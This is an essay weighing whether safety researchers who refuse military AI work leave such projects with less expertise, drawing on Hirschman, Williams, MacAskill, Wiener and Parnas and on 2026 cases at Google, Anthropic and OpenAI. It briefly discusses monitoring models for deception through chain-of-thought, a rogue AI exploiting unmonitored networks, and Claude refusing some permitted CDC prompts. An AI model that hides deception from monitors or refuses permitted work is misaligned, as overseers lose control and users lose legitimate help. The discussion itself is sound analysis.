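# Does conscientious refusal leave military AI with the least safety expertise?

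## The question and the five claims it depends on

Some scientists and engineers refuse to work on weapons because they believe the work is wrong. In artificial intelligence, a few of those who refuse are safety specialists. Alex Turner was an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Turner resigned in 2026 after Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), but the contract still went ahead.

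Turner may have been right to leave, but his leaving may still have done harm. If the people who object to military AI also know the most about keeping AI under control, the most dangerous projects may end up with the least of that knowledge. The general pattern is conscientious sorting, in which people choose or refuse jobs according to their moral objections, so that some workplaces end up with few objectors even if nobody plans it. Companies sort themselves in the same way when they decide which contracts to sign. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused in early 2026 to drop two limits on military use. By September, about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to an official whom Vincent (2026) quotes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

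### Two different reasons to refuse

Most of the recent refusals object to a military using AI to kill people with too little human control or to watch its own citizens. A different worry is that AI itself is dangerous, because a capable enough system might pursue goals nobody gave it and resist correction. The two worries are easy to confuse because the same person can hold both. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has acted on each. Turner recounts that Hinton left the United States in the 1980s because he disapproved of military funding for AI, and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers.

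The two worries can push people towards different jobs. Someone who objects only to surveillance can build a civilian chatbot with a clear conscience. Someone who fears AI itself may refuse to build the chatbot but see good reason to take a job checking the military's models, because an unmonitored model inside a defence network is close to the worst case they fear. Turner has both worries. He left over weapons and the mass profiling of citizens, but he also warns that a military data centre without people who can spot a deceptive model would suit a rogue AI very well. He did not object to all military work. The contract terms he drafted for Google would have ruled out targeting without human control but allowed missile defence.

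Refusals can also rest on doubts about whether the technology works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told defence officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. He also said in public that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access they wanted. A more reliable model would address the worry about mistakes but not the worry about conscience. If a survey's only question is whether engineers would work on military AI, its results will therefore group together people who would change their minds for quite different reasons.

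### Four kinds of safety expertise

Safety expertise means skill in preventing a system from causing unintended harm. The system might be, for example, an AI tool that searches drone video and proposes targets to an officer. People in at least four occupations could claim this expertise, but an expert in one of them can be a novice in another.

A system safety engineer starts by listing ways the tool could hurt someone, such as showing an hour-old position as current or continuing to track after the operator has pressed cancel. The engineer rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, traces its causes through the sensors, software and crew, and pushes for a design change before settling for a warning label or training course. Meetings and paperwork take up a good part of the day, because a senior person has to sign off on any remaining risk.

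An independent tester works for someone other than the developer. In the US Department of Defense (DoD, also known as the Pentagon and, since September 2025, as the Department of War), the most senior testers work in the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether weapons work before the forces field them. A tester designs trials that resemble real use, with bad weather, jamming and a tired crew, then counts the failures and writes a report. To test a language model, testers instead give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this method in its account of how Claude gets approval.

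Alignment researchers work on the model itself. They adjust its training, design situations that could lead it to lie or cheat, and build automatic monitors to detect when it does. Much of the monitoring relies on the "chain of thought", the notes a model writes while it works through a problem. These notes are not a perfectly accurate record of what the model is doing, but Turner expects any credible argument for the safety of a Google DeepMind system to rely heavily on them. Making that argument requires trained people with access to the notes.

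Specialists in preventing civilian harm work on the use of force. They keep lists of hospitals and schools, estimate how many bystanders a given bomb would kill in a given building at a given hour, and later investigate reported deaths. Military lawyers work beside them, reviewing whether a new weapon may lawfully be used. That review can come late, but the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) points out that purchasing terms can influence how a system is designed in the first place.

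Conscientious refusal probably affects some of these occupations more than others. A system safety engineer at a missile company has already chosen defence work, whereas most alignment researchers joined civilian laboratories that later took on the military as a customer. We could therefore infer little about the supply of system safety engineers from a shortage of alignment researchers, or vice versa.

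### How a commercial model reaches military users

Defence companies usually build a weapon to a government's specification. Models such as Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT are commercial products first, and the military buys access to them. The federal government most commonly buys AI as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). But many of the big military deals appear to be "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026), explains that the protections in such an agreement depend on what the two sides negotiate. In July 2025 DoD signed prototype deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,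 Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork.

A military can also get a model through another company's product. Scientific American reported that Claude first reached classified work in late 2024 on a platform from Palantir, a defence software company. The relevant terms may then be in a private agreement between the model's developer and the other company.

Whatever the route, the AI company normally attaches usage terms. Anthropic's terms for military customers permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but kept two red lines (uses that a company or person says they will not support): lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every DoD contract for AI services. This term, also called "all lawful purposes", lets the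 military use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits from the company. Anthropic refused the term, but its rivals agreed to it.

Companies enforce their usage terms partly by training their models to decline certain tasks. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem. That version also has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

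The AI company's inability to see how its model is used comes largely from where the model runs. A classified network is a government computer network for secret work, isolated from the public internet and usually from the AI company's monitoring. The District Court found that once Claude is running on one, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. Cloud companies and DoD test each new model before it goes into service, and Anthropic's role is to respond to their feedback. Google's managers reassured staff that the military would get "API access only", which sounds like the military would send requests to Google over a connection that Google could monitor. Turner guesses that the military actually has a set of Google servers inside a sealed cluster that sends nothing back to Google.

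OpenAI describes a more open arrangement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says that its models run only in the cloud, that it operates its own "safety stack" of automatic checks on their use, and that safety and alignment researchers with government security clearances are "in the loop". Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these researchers see, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section in the copy of the contract that The Intercept obtained. Tillipman notes that nobody has settled whether the safety stack or the "any lawful use" standard would prevail if OpenAI's checks blocked something lawful.

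Government policy since then has tended to favour DoD. In June 2026 President Trump instructed the national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The instruction, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires testing and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. Only government employees, contractors and the few company researchers with a clearance can monitor and correct a model on a classified network, which excludes anyone who refuses military work.

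### Five claims behind a "yes"

The suspicion that refusal makes military AI more dangerous rests on five claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. Objectors decline military work. Disapproval is much commoner than departure. More than 600 Google employees joined a letter against classified AI contracts, yet when Turner published his essay he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of security for Android phones.

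2. Objectors hold a disproportionate share of safety expertise. Suppose that 100 engineers could work on a project, 10 of them with safety training, and that 30 of the 100 refuse. If 3 of the safety people are among those 30, the project can still draw on 7 in 70, the same 10% as before. If 6 of them are, it can draw on 4 in 70, which is under 6%. In both cases the project has fewer safety people to choose from, but only in the second does refusal thin out safety skill faster than other skill.

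3. Their places stay empty or go to less skilled people. The usual name for the issue is replaceability: the effect of taking a job is the difference between what you would do in it and what the person hired instead would do. The same goes for companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff to expect at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted. A supplier with fewer scruples may have less safety skill as well, but that needs showing. In October Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether DoD had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

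4. The missing skill would have changed outcomes. An expert whose warnings nobody has to heed may change very little. Hegseth's January strategy put it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a line that Tillipman quotes. An alignment researcher working under that instruction might win some arguments, but would start from behind.

5. Refusal does not reduce risk by more than the lost skill adds. Refusing can delay a project or embarrass its sponsors into better terms. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, leaving an organisation in decline, from voice, complaining from within it, and real cases tend to mix them. Days after announcing its Pentagon deal, OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance. Tillipman puts this down to a public backlash that included a letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. They were using voice,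 but in support of a company that had refused.

If the first three claims are true, military AI has less safety expertise than it could have had. The conclusion that refusing did harm also requires the last two. Someone who thinks each of the five claims is 70% likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about 17%. The claims are not really independent, since a scarce skill is also hard to replace, so the true figure could well be higher. Still, an argument with this many steps needs more support than sounding plausible at first.

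There are three main positions on these claims. The first holds that refusal leaves dangerous work to less careful people, and accepts all five claims. Defenders of refusal mainly dispute claim 5, because they think withholding skilled labour slows or restrains dangerous projects. Some of them, including Turner, also dispute claim 4, because they doubt that well-meaning insiders achieve much. The third position focuses on claim 4. It holds that safety depends on who has the authority to stop or change a project, and that without this authority it matters little whether an objector or someone else takes the job.

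## The case that refusal leaves dangerous work to less careful people

Albert Hirschman distinguished exit from voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite fierce competition from trucks. Trucks competed even for hauling peanuts hundreds of miles to the coast, a job that should suit a train. Hirschman argued that the trucks had drawn away the customers who would otherwise have complained most, while public money covered the lost revenue.

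People who think refusal makes military AI more dangerous similarly worry that the safety researchers who leave may be the ones whose complaints would have had the most effect.

### Why the best critics leave first

Hirschman noticed that when a product gets worse, the customers who valued it most can be the first to leave, whereas a price rise first drives away those who barely wanted it. The customers who valued it most feel the loss of quality most, and they will pay more or go to more trouble for something better if it exists. They were also the people who understood what had gone wrong and had the patience to keep complaining. Once they have gone, managers hear fewer and vaguer complaints, so they fix less. Quality falls again, and the most demanding of the remaining customers start to look elsewhere.

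This spiral happens only if critics have a better alternative and managers can tolerate losing them, since otherwise the departures would alarm the managers. Hirschman meant the argument to cover members of organisations as well as customers, and AI companies seem to meet at least the first condition. Meghan Bobrowsky reported in the Wall Street Journal, in an article Low (2026) reposted, that senior people left OpenAI over their values after its Pentagon deal and that Anthropic gained an advantage in hiring. Any safety specialists who moved to Anthropic took their skill to the company whose models the military was about to drop. But not everyone who left was a safety specialist. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned on "principle" according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), worked on robotics and hardware.

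Hirschman originally assumed that people give up little by leaving, unless loyalty holds them back, and that complaining takes a lot of time and effort. In a later essay that reused the title *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that he had underrated complaining, which he called voice, partly because the effort it takes can turn into a benefit. Employees also lose more by leaving than customers do. Turner used vacation days to draft his contract terms for Google, but he lost his salary when he resigned and was unemployed when he published his essay.

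Later research supports the idea that alternatives matter. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model in which customers complain more in concentrated markets, where they have few alternatives, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. A researcher with three job offers is perhaps like a passenger with a choice of three airlines. But a researcher who goes elsewhere still has to live in a world with the military's AI, while a passenger who switches can avoid the old airline. Hirschman saw good reason to stay in an organisation and argue when its output affects everyone, members or not.

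### George the chemist

Hirschman's argument concerns what happens to an organisation, not whether a particular person ought to take a job they find repugnant. The best-known example of that choice is in the philosopher Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), which imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

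George says no, because he opposes such research. The older man replies that he is not keen on it either, but the laboratory will carry on regardless. He says that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will push the research faster. The older man wants George partly because the other chemist's zeal alarms him.

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone's well-being, and by that standard George should accept. His family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Only his unhappiness at work counts against accepting.

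Williams thought this reasoning had at least two defects, which *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, discusses separately. The first is its doctrine of negative responsibility, under which we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. George would then have to answer for the other chemist's weapons as if they were his own. The second concerns integrity, by which Williams meant that people build their lives around a few deep commitments and that their actions should flow from these. If George must drop his opposition whenever somebody else's plans give it bad consequences, it was hardly a commitment.

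Williams did not think a utilitarian could defend George's refusal by counting the guilt he would feel in the job. If accepting the job is right, a utilitarian has to regard that guilt as a mistake, and it would be odd to let a mistake settle the question.

Williams did not think integrity should always take priority. In a companion case, a traveller, Jim, can save 19 captives by shooting one who would die anyway, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) accepts Williams's verdict on George but doubts that many people choosing a career are in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the work, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe oil companies only because people who work for them usually add to emissions. If she could reduce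 emissions by working for one, her deeper commitment to cutting emissions would be a reason to take the job. MacAskill's historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research.

How well this reply works depends on why the researcher refuses. If she objects only to accidental deaths and could prevent more of them by joining, refusing defeats her own purpose. But refusing is not self-defeating for someone who thinks it wrong to help even an accurate machine choose whom to kill, and Williams's objection still stands in that case.

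### Replaceability, with numbers

MacAskill wrote mainly to defend taking a well-paid job to give the money away. He illustrates replaceability with a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, the worker's real contribution is one life a week. The same subtraction applies to the harm a worker does. He classes the arms industry, petrochemicals and some kinds of finance as "morally controversial", and distinguishes them from "reprehensible" work such as contract killing, which he does not defend.

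One of MacAskill's cases applies to safety work even without donations. A trader whose deals hurt the poor, but who avoids the most damaging ones, does less harm than the person who would otherwise have had her job, so she has a moral reason to take it even if it pays no more than a harmless one. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than somebody else would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler is an awkward model for a safety engineer, though, because he did good partly by making the factories less productive. A safety engineer makes a weapon more dependable, which may lead commanders to use it more often.

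How many lives a safety specialist saves by taking a military job depends on who would replace her, how many reported faults get fixed, and what work she gives up. Suppose an AI targeting tool has 20 faults, each of which will kill one bystander unless it is fixed. Maya, a safety specialist, would find 15 of them, and the person hired if she refused would find 5. Managers fix 80% of reported faults, so they would fix 12 with Maya in the job and 4 with her replacement. Joining would therefore save 8 lives. But Maya would also have to leave a civilian job in which she saves 3 more lives than her successor would, so the move saves 5 lives overall.

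| Situation | Faults Maya finds | Faults her replacement finds | Share managers fix | Lives saved by joining | Net of the 3 lost elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless replacement, attentive managers | 15 | 5 | 80% | 8 | +5 |
| Replacement nearly as careful | 15 | 13 | 80% | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Managers who rarely listen | 15 | 5 | 10% | 1 | −2 |

Maya's skill is the same in every row, but she should take the job only in the first. If her replacement would be careless, she breaks even when managers fix 30% of the problems she reports. If she had no authority and nobody acted on her reports, she would save no one by joining and would still give up the 3 lives she could have saved elsewhere.

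The calculation also assumes that somebody will fill the post. If nobody does and the project goes ahead anyway, joining looks even better, because Maya saves 12 lives, or 9 overall. But if the military will not use the tool until it has a safety specialist, her refusal prevents all 20 deaths for as long as the post stays empty. Someone who urges Maya to join therefore has to believe that the project will go ahead without her and that it will go noticeably worse. Both can be true, but the rarer her skill, the less certain it is that the project would continue without her.

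In real job markets, replacements come in chains, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* If Maya gets the job, her rival may go to another weapons project and be careless there. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Todd founded, partly retreated from its earlier position in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). It advises readers not to conclude from replaceability that a job has little impact without a much more detailed analysis, and notes that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. The point about fit favours joining if alignment researchers are unusually good at catching a deceptive model, but it is a much weaker reason for an alignment researcher to take a job estimating bomb damage, where they would be a beginner.

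### Recent appeals to stay

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In January 2025, in *Ten people on the inside*, he imagined an AI company in a hurry, with managers who say they care about safety but don't act on it, and only ten staff who take seriously the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. "Ten is much better than zero", he wrote, and he wanted every major developer to have at least a few such people. They could gather evidence of danger, add safeguards, and work on making models trustworthy enough to rely on. Because they would have little influence, their safeguards would have to require few resources and cause colleagues hardly any trouble. Researchers outside the company could help by producing work that the ten could use.

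Shlegeris evidently gave the advice more directly in the discussion that followed, in a reply under the question *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*. He usually tells people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He exempts Anthropic because it already has many people who would try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more adds less. By the same replaceability argument, a researcher may be worth more at a careless company than at a careful one.

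Other commenters thought Shlegeris had overestimated what ten people could do. Ten researchers out of a thousand might expect 1% of the company's computing power. Shlegeris had assumed 3%, while a commenter drawing on experience at Google guessed 0.3%. That commenter thought even 0.3% was enough for useful work. The commenter's more basic objection was that almost every useful safeguard makes somebody's job harder. A possible exception was checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact, but on a classified network even that would need a researcher with a security clearance.

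Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, defended the company's Pentagon deal in *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend* (2026). He would have preferred OpenAI to focus on science, health care and education, and to leave any necessary weapons or spying work to another company. But since OpenAI had signed, he wanted it to treat mass surveillance like the risk of AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, with tests and safeguards. He argued that the safeguards need not be perfect, because anyone spying on a whole population would have to evade them many times undetected. One commenter replied that such spying could look just like ordinary data analysis, and thought even a 50% chance of OpenAI stopping a determined government department was a stretch. If the commenter is right, having careful people build the safeguards may not help much.

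Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, makes a similar case. In an interview that Turner quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis recalls giving up on making DeepMind legally independent and "leaning into Google" instead. He says that earning the trust of Google's leaders allowed him to take part in their decisions about safety.

Dario Amodei gives a different reason for supplying the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026), he appeals to the defence of democracies against autocratic rivals. A researcher could accept that and still think their own safety skills would make no difference. Few people, if any, have publicly urged alignment researchers to take jobs in the Pentagon itself. The nearest equivalent may be the role OpenAI has promised for researchers with security clearances.

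### What insiders would need

Insiders have some advantage in knowing what is going on, but at an AI company it may be small. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Shlegeris's median guess is that the information from a job there is as useful as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. The advantage would probably be much larger in classified work, since outsiders may never learn what insiders know. But knowing about a fault only helps if the insider can get someone to fix it.

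Insiders also have to keep caring about safety. MacAskill lists burnout and corruption by colleagues among the risks of a job that offends one's values, and suggests keeping like-minded company and declaring one's intentions in public, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. A contributor to the forum thread *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War* (2026) similarly warns safety staff who still want to work at OpenAI that the job will be psychologically taxing and that, without precautions, they may well forget why they joined. A security clearance would make both of MacAskill's remedies harder to use, because it limits what a person can discuss with friends or say in public.

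Hirschman saw another problem in the behaviour of officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Johnson is said to have greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Having a dissenter present let everyone feel that they had heard the other side, and his colleagues could discount his objections in advance because they knew what he would say. The officials could also tell themselves that the worse the policy became, the more important it was to stay. Turner suspects something similar happened at Google, where Hassabis's place in the leadership produced no binding limits in the military contract.

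Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. An alignment researcher may be right that a project would be more dangerous without her. But if her managers know she stays for that reason, they also know they can overrule her without losing her.

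## The case for refusing

Defenders of refusal give at least four reasons for it. Joining a weapons project can make someone complicit in what the weapon does. It can also lend an expert's good name to a project that does not deserve it. Specialists who are hard to replace may be able to slow a project if they refuse as a group. And people who promise to refuse but then stay are harder to believe the next time they promise.

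Of the four arguments, only the one about slowing the project fails completely if the project would go ahead unchanged. The other three can still hold, but they are then less persuasive to someone whose main worry is how many people the weapon will kill.

### Complicity

*Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener spent part of the Second World War developing a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun. Less than two years after the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for a wartime government committee. Wiener refused and published his reply.

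In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that sharing scientific information is not always innocent. In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He thought guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to be careful about whom he gave his ideas to.

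Wiener did not expect to stop the missile. The government owned the paper and could supply a copy, so he called his refusal a "pro forma" protest, though he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question in public. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of "limited utility". Wiener had more or less admitted this, but the criticism does not answer his reason for refusing, because someone can decline to take part in a wrong without having to show that declining will prevent it.

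Wiener's view of missiles is less convincing now that a guided weapon can hit one building and spare the next. The philosopher John Forge does not think accuracy settles the matter. His *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) starts from the principle that it is wrong to harm people without justification. A weapons researcher doing calculations in a laboratory harms nobody directly, so Forge adds a "means principle", under which it is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified.

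Weapons research mainly produces designs, and a design outlasts the emergency that prompted it. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented the AK-47 rifle to protect the Soviet Union, but Soviet troops later carried it in Afghanistan, and al-Qaeda used it in Iraq. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for an atomic bomb because he feared a Nazi one, but by the time the Americans had built theirs, it was clear that Germany had no bomb programme. Forge concludes that designers cannot know whether the eventual uses of their work will be justified. Making weapons more accurate does not solve this problem, because a bomb precise enough to hit a bridge and spare the hospital beside it can also be used to target the hospital.

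Forge counts the software that weapons need as weapons research, so his argument seems to cover much of the safety work on an AI targeting tool. A specialist who removes the tool's faults makes it better at hitting whatever its users choose. The argument applies less clearly to other safety jobs. An investigator who counts the dead after an air strike does not design anything, and an alignment researcher who builds a monitor to catch deceptive models is not obviously providing a means to harm.

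People who don't work on weapons can have the same worry. Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids. She resigned in October 2026, telling Biddle that she could not go on working for a company that was going to help kill people (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). When a company sells one general-purpose model to everybody, anyone who improves it may also be improving the military's copy.

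Jai Galliott, an ethicist who has worked for military forces, agrees with Forge that designers share responsibility for killings they could foresee, but he thinks this is a reason to take part. In Galliott and Forge (2021), *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that people with the skill and resources to fix a problem have a greater duty to do so, and that fixing it is costly once a "less reputable manufacturer" has taken over. For example, designers could make a weapon abort its strike when it recognises a Red Cross symbol, or program in the locations of schools and hospitals.

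Wiener came to share some of Galliott's worry. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) feared that scientists who suppressed the new technology of automatic control would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. But rather than join those engineers, he wanted the public to understand the technology, and he meant to keep his own research in fields far from war, such as physiology.

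Forge's reply to Galliott relies on the difference between a weapon and its design. Forge thinks Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But tanks of the same design helped crush the East German uprising of 1953.

That is a good reply about inventing a new weapon, but a weaker one about adding a safeguard to a weapon that will exist anyway, because the safeguard can be copied with the rest of the design, at least until somebody removes it. Forge allows people to provide new means of harm if they have good reason to believe this will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, and a safety specialist might sometimes meet that test. His argument therefore depends on what the refused work would have done, though not on whether refusing stops the project. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to help choose whom to kill doesn't need to predict the work's effects.

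### Credibility

David Parnas was a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had no general objection to weapons. In 1985 he joined a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), President Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned in June, after its first meeting, and sent eight short essays with his letter.

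Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust missile-defense software. It would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of the attack, and nobody could test it in realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Programmers usually make software reliable by correcting it in use. Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But a missile attack might be over in half an hour, too soon for programmers to make corrections.

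The last essay is about people who accepted the project's funding. Several had told Parnas they knew the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest when the public was paying for the project hoping for a working defence. As a military consultant, he had seen talented contractors take approaches they thought unwise because the customer had asked for them, and customers adopt positions they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in them. An expert who joins such a project and keeps quiet about her doubts gives others another reason to believe in it.

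Other scientists shared this concern. In a pledge reproduced by the American Physical Society, science and engineering faculty promised to take no SDI money. The signers wrote that taking part would lend their institutions' names to a programme of "dubious scientific validity" while its backers were seeking more support in Congress.

This argument applies particularly to safety experts because their presence also reassures the public. OpenAI's promise of researchers "in the loop" comforts people who cannot check what those researchers see. A researcher who believes nobody can adequately monitor a model on a classified network might do more good by saying so publicly than by joining the team that monitors it.

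Withdrawing has a drawback, though. Parnas complained that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software, and when he left, the panel also lost a member with long experience of weapons software in aircraft. He did not leave military work altogether, and was still advising the Navy when Mohr (1985) reported his resignation in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

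Parnas might also have been wrong. He predicted in his letter that the Pentagon would easily find software experts who disagreed with him, and it already had some on the panel. Commander James Offutt, the official who received the letter, conceded to Mohr that current programming methods would probably not be reliable enough. But he said the research was meant to find better ones, and he expected computer simulation to provide realistic tests. Two panel members who stayed, Chuck Seitz and Danny Cohen, defended the project against Parnas in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seitz argued that engineers could arrange the system as a hierarchy of separate modules, which would make it easier to build and test. If Seitz was right, Parnas had damaged public confidence in a defence that could have worked.

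In *“Star Wars” Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate, Bowyer (2002) judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas. Roughly, Parnas said that nobody could test the system, and Seitz answered that engineers could build it. Bowyer adds that even an untrustworthy system might have had political uses, since some of Reagan's supporters credit SDI with helping to bring down the Soviet Union. Parnas can accept this, because he wanted the President and the public to know that the software could not be trusted, and a government that knows this may still decide to go ahead.

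An expert should not feign confidence, whether or not anyone listens to her doubts, so this part of the argument holds even if her refusal changes nothing. But her resignation takes credibility away from a project only if people hear about it and understand why she left.

Refusers can also claim more authority than they have. APS's *Interface with the Public* warns that people may mistake a scientist's signature for an expert opinion when she has not studied the technical question and is expressing a political view. An engineer who leaves an AI company because she opposes war has given no evidence that its models are out of control. Parnas's argument applies only to specialists who doubt that anyone can make a project work safely.

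### Withholding scarce skills

Refusal might also make a project slower or more expensive. Suppose it needs 10 specialists and 40 people could do the work. If 20 of them refuse, managers can still fill every post, though they may have to pay more. If 35 refuse, five posts stay empty, and managers have to wait, train newcomers or do without.

Turner made a bet of this kind at Google. He thought the company would hardly notice 100 ordinary research engineers quitting but might care about 10 who were hard to replace. Then he decided that one might be enough. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter account of his resignation, he says that losing Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, would have been a disaster for the company. Turner also had a practical reason to avoid a larger coalition. Managers could offer a few members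 huge bonuses to stay, and the rest, unsure who was still committed, might give up.

Safety specialists gain less power from being scarce than Dean does. A project that cannot find people to make its model work has to wait, but if it cannot find people to check the model for deception, its managers may skip the checks and finish on time. Safety specialists can delay a project only if a law, a contract or a cautious commander requires their approval before anyone uses the system. The scarcity argument therefore gives the builders of a system a better reason to refuse than it gives the people who make it safe.

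Collective refusals can also look bigger than they are. APS asks whether it would be misleading for a graduate student to renounce SDI money if she never meant to apply for any. Her signature might influence Congress, but the project would not lose a worker. Persuasion may have been the main aim. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson wanted to show the public that scientists did not think the system would work, according to *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

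A boycott meant to create a shortage of experts has to recruit widely, which can mean pressing colleagues to join. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" about such pressure. Siekevitz, in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, replied that politics had already shaped the funding. He argued that scientists had no duty to accept it and should be free to tell one another why they refused.

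The most damaging objection to refusing is that the customer can go elsewhere. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he drafted for Google, and that Elon Musk's company xAI would still have supplied its models. But he argues that Google could have walked away, and that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier. He thinks seeing another giant company defy the government would have made the whole industry bolder.

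It might have, but a coalition without xAI could deny the military only some of the best models. If the remaining supplier were also less careful, the boycott would produce the outcome that critics of refusal fear, at least until the coalition won better terms. This argument depends on results more than the other three do, and a partly successful boycott could be worse than an unsuccessful one.

### Keeping a promise

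Google DeepMind, Dean and Hassabis signed a 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon appears to violate the pledge, because Google gave up the ability to restrict how the military uses its models. He sees three honest options for signers: explain how staying at Google is consistent with the pledge, admit they no longer hold to it and say why, or quit.

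Part of Turner's argument is that people should keep their promises even when doing so requires sacrifice. He thinks Dean and Hassabis would still be bound by their pledge if they had done everything they could to stop the contract and failed. This argument doesn't depend on a resignation achieving anything, but it applies only to people who made a pledge, so an alignment researcher who never signed one would break no promise by staying.

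Turner argues that refusing also protects bargaining power. When people sign a pledge and then stay while their company does what they pledged to oppose, everyone who negotiates with them learns, in Turner's words, that "these safety people will not act". Others then take their next commitment less seriously and eventually stop believing their commitments at all. This matters well beyond weapons, because a safety team that says it will not support the release of a dangerous model is relying on managers to believe it.

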